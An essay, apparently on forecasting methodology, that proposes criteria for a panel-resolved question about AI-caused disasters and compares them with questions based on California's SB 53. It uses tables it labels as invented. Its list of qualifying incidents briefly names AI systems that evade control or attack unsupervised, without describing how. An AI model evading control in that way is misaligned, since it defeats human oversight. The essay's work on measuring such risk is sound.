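> **Between 2027 and 2030, will AI add more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, to a single incident, in the judgment of a panel?** This question resolves yes if the panel finds it more likely than not that an incident began after this question opened and between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 (UTC), anywhere in the world, and that within a year of its start it killed or seriously injured at least 51 more people than it would have without AI, or caused over $1 billion more in losses (in January 2027 US dollars). **AI** means software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, regardless of who built or ran it, how much computing its training took, or whether its weights are public. **An incident** is one attack or campaign by the same people, or one failure. Separate errors that affect different users count together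 only if a single fault or change caused them. **Serious injury** means an injury or illness that requires at least one night in hospital. **Losses** are repair costs, stolen or destroyed property, and lost income, but not falls in share prices. **Without AI** means that the same people had no AI system of any kind, but did have books, websites, ordinary software and whatever human help they actually received. If AI was doing a job, the panel imagines competent people or ordinary software doing it instead. An attack with conventional weapons by a country's armed forces counts only if no person chose or approved the target. Incidents that could count include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, killing, extortion or theft by an unsupervised system; harm by a system that evades control; and a mistake by a supervised system. The panel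 may use official reports, court documents, published technical investigations, company statements and reports by established news organisations, and does not need official confirmation. If evidence is secret, missing or disputed, the panel decides on what is public, and does not treat secrecy as evidence for either answer. The panel has five members (the author enters their names here before the question opens), who may not work for or invest in an AI developer, or forecast on this question. Each gives a probability that the incident qualifies, and the median decides. The panel publishes the probabilities and its reasons, and the platform replaces any member who cannot serve. The panel considers an incident if, by 31 December 2032, one of the sources above has reported harm above either figure and evidence that AI was involved. A yes is final when the panel announces it, and a no becomes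 final on 31 March 2033.

The gang's hospital attack using a foreign open-weight model would resolve this question as yes if they couldn't have done it without AI. The panel would not need to know how many operations went into training the model.

The headline mentions the panel because many people will read only the headline of a question about catastrophe, and it should tell them who decides. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one contributor argues that it is very hard to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline, and gives the example of a US debt market on the exchange Kalshi in which many traders lost real money.

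### What the legal conditions cost

How much the two kinds of question differ depends on how many disasters fail each legal condition. Nobody has good data on that, so the numbers in this table are invented. Each figure in the middle column is the chance that a disaster meets the condition if it has met the ones above it, so the calculation doesn't assume that the conditions are independent.

| Condition | Chance of meeting it | Probability remaining |
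|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | | 10% |
| The model is above the computing threshold | 0.5 | 5% |
| The conduct is on SB 53's list | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| The public-information exclusion does not apply | 0.8 | 2.8% |
| The risk was foreseeable | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| Someone establishes the developer's contribution | 0.7 | 1.8% |

The right forecast for the statute-based question is therefore about 1.8%. Using it as the chance of a catastrophe would underestimate that chance by a factor of nearly six. Removing the computing threshold, the harshest condition, would raise the forecast to only about 3.5%. The table also leaves out the statute's narrower idea of property damage, which would lower the result further.

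The ratio changes if more of the danger comes from models the law doesn't cover. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, the chance of harm in a four-year period rises, the share from models above the threshold falls, and the other four conditions stay the same.

| Period starting | Chance of harm | Share from models above the threshold | Statute-based forecast | Harm divided by forecast |
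|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 50% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| 2029 | 12% | 35% | 1.5% | 8.1 |
| 2031 | 15% | 25% | 1.3% | 11.3 |

The danger grows by half while the statute-based forecast falls by a quarter. The forecast falls whenever the covered share shrinks by a larger factor than the danger grows. A minister who followed only that forecast would conclude that things were getting safer, even if every forecaster were perfectly accurate.

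### Asking both questions

The remedy is to publish the harm question with a second question based on the statute: "If the first question resolves yes, will the panel also find that an incident behind that answer was harm from a catastrophic risk, as section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defined the term on 29 September 2025?" If the first question resolves no, the second should too. Any event that resolves the second question yes then also resolves the first yes, so the gap between the two forecasts is the probability of a disaster outside SB 53's definition. With the invented numbers, the gap is 8.2 percentage points.

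Without that link, the gap is harder to interpret. SB 53 requires only a material contribution from AI, so an attack that would have been just as deadly without AI could meet its definition but not count toward the harm question. Such cases would shrink the gap, making it understate how many disasters the law misses.

People already subtract forecasts in this way. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, takes the 80% forecast on Metaculus' malfunction question, subtracts the 25% for the harder version, and gets a 55% chance of a disaster that meets only the easier thresholds. The subtraction is valid because any disaster that meets the harder thresholds also meets the easier ones.

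The medians of two groups of forecasters may not fit together so neatly. Metaculus can put related questions on one page, where forecasters can see when their answers conflict, but each question still has its own median. The Forecasting Research Institute used a better method when it asked experts about global catastrophes from AI and from any cause. It divided each respondent's estimate for AI by their estimate for any cause, then took the median of those ratios. For a future with rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about 67% of the risk to AI. Someone running the paired questions could likewise calculate each forecaster's covered share, which is about 18% in the example, and take the median.

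Scores give forecasters little reason to get the smaller number right. A wrong probability worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the error, so a forecaster who answers 5% when the right answer is 1.8% loses only about 0.001 on average. Metaculus' conditional questions could instead ask directly how likely a disaster is to be covered. But the site annuls a conditional forecast if its condition doesn't come true, so if harm had a 10% chance of happening, there would be a 90% chance that no forecasts were scored. The gap is therefore better evidence when forecasters publish their reasons with their numbers.

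Legislators left some disasters out on purpose, so a wide gap doesn't prove bad drafting. A growing gap would still be a useful sign to them that it was time for the further legislation that SB 53's findings anticipate.

### When the statutory wording is the right choice

Some forecasts need the statute's original wording, including its conditions on computing power and developers. A frontier developer's lawyers want to know how likely the company is to face a reporting duty, and an insurer may want to know how likely the company is to face a penalty. The Office of Emergency Services needs to know how many incident reports to expect. A terrorist attack using a small foreign model would create no duty under SB 53 and no reports to review, so including it would make these forecasts worse.

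Statutory text is also stable and public in a way that a question author's wording is not. On Manifold, the creator of the market on $1 billion in losses explained which kinds of human involvement count after trading had begun. A question author can't amend SB 53, and if the question specifies the version by date, later amendments by the legislature won't change the question's meaning either. Forecasters will also be able to use new interpretations of the statute's terms by lawyers, agencies and perhaps one day judges, whereas nobody outside the panel will interpret the redraft's definition of "without AI".

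Some statute-based questions require no interpretation. For example, a question about the number of incidents in the Office of Emergency Services' annual summary would need no panel, because the state would already have applied the definition. The question's author would need a fallback, though, since the law doesn't expressly require the summary to give a number.

The hardest objection to the redraft is that it moves disputes to the panel instead of removing them. Anyone can read a statute's unclear words and argue about them in advance, but the future opinions of five panelists are harder to study. A clairvoyant can see what will happen but not what would have happened without AI. The redraft passes the clairvoyance test only because it is about the panel's finding, so forecasters are partly forecasting the panel.

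A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey is a recent example of the confusion this can cause. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum writer titotal, criticised it for mixing beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about a panel's accuracy, and said respondents had probably misread it. The survey team changed the wording in its document but maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings. Instead of the mixed question, titotal recommended asking directly about progress and adding separate questions that could be scored. The redraft could likewise include an unscored question about the chance of the harm itself, whatever the panel might say.

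Gil partly defends panels. When it is hard to write criteria that are both clear and faithful to the question's purpose, some discretion can help, because a trusted arbiter can follow that purpose. Discretion is a significant problem for forecasters only if the arbiter is hard to predict. A panel could make itself more predictable by ruling on a dozen invented disasters before the question opens and publishing the probabilities. If its members disagreed widely, the author would learn that the wording needs more work in time to change it.

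A mediocre panel might also distort the result less than the legal conditions do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which AI really made the difference, and an 8% chance of one in which the attackers used a chatbot without much effect. If the panel wrongly rejects 40% of the first kind and wrongly accepts 25% of the second, the question resolves yes about 8% of the time (6% + 2%, ignoring the chance of both). That is much closer to 10% than the statute-based 1.8%, although a quarter of the yes answers would be wrong.

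This defence weakens as AI spreads. Once nearly every attacker uses a chatbot, the panel has to judge almost every large attack. If the chance of an irrelevant disaster rose to 30%, the same panel would produce more false answers than true ones (7.5% against 6%).

Even with clearer criteria and easier subjects, resolvers disagree. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions that their system had selected as unambiguous, and the agents disagreed on 131 of them, about 9%. People would surely disagree more often about a counterfactual involving a disaster.

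The redraft does worst on the biological attack that killed 200 people. If no transcripts survive, the panel has to guess whether AI help at least doubled the group's chance of success, and the best trial of such help couldn't establish that even for an average novice. *AI safety forecasting questions* expresses doubt about using a council for its question on the risk of extinction or takeover from much larger training runs, because the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". The same is true of this panel. The rule on secrecy stops it from treating a missing transcript as a reason to say no, but it still lacks the evidence the transcript would have provided. The five panelists would each record a probability close to 50%, and whether the median fell above or below that line would depend largely on whom the question's author had chosen.
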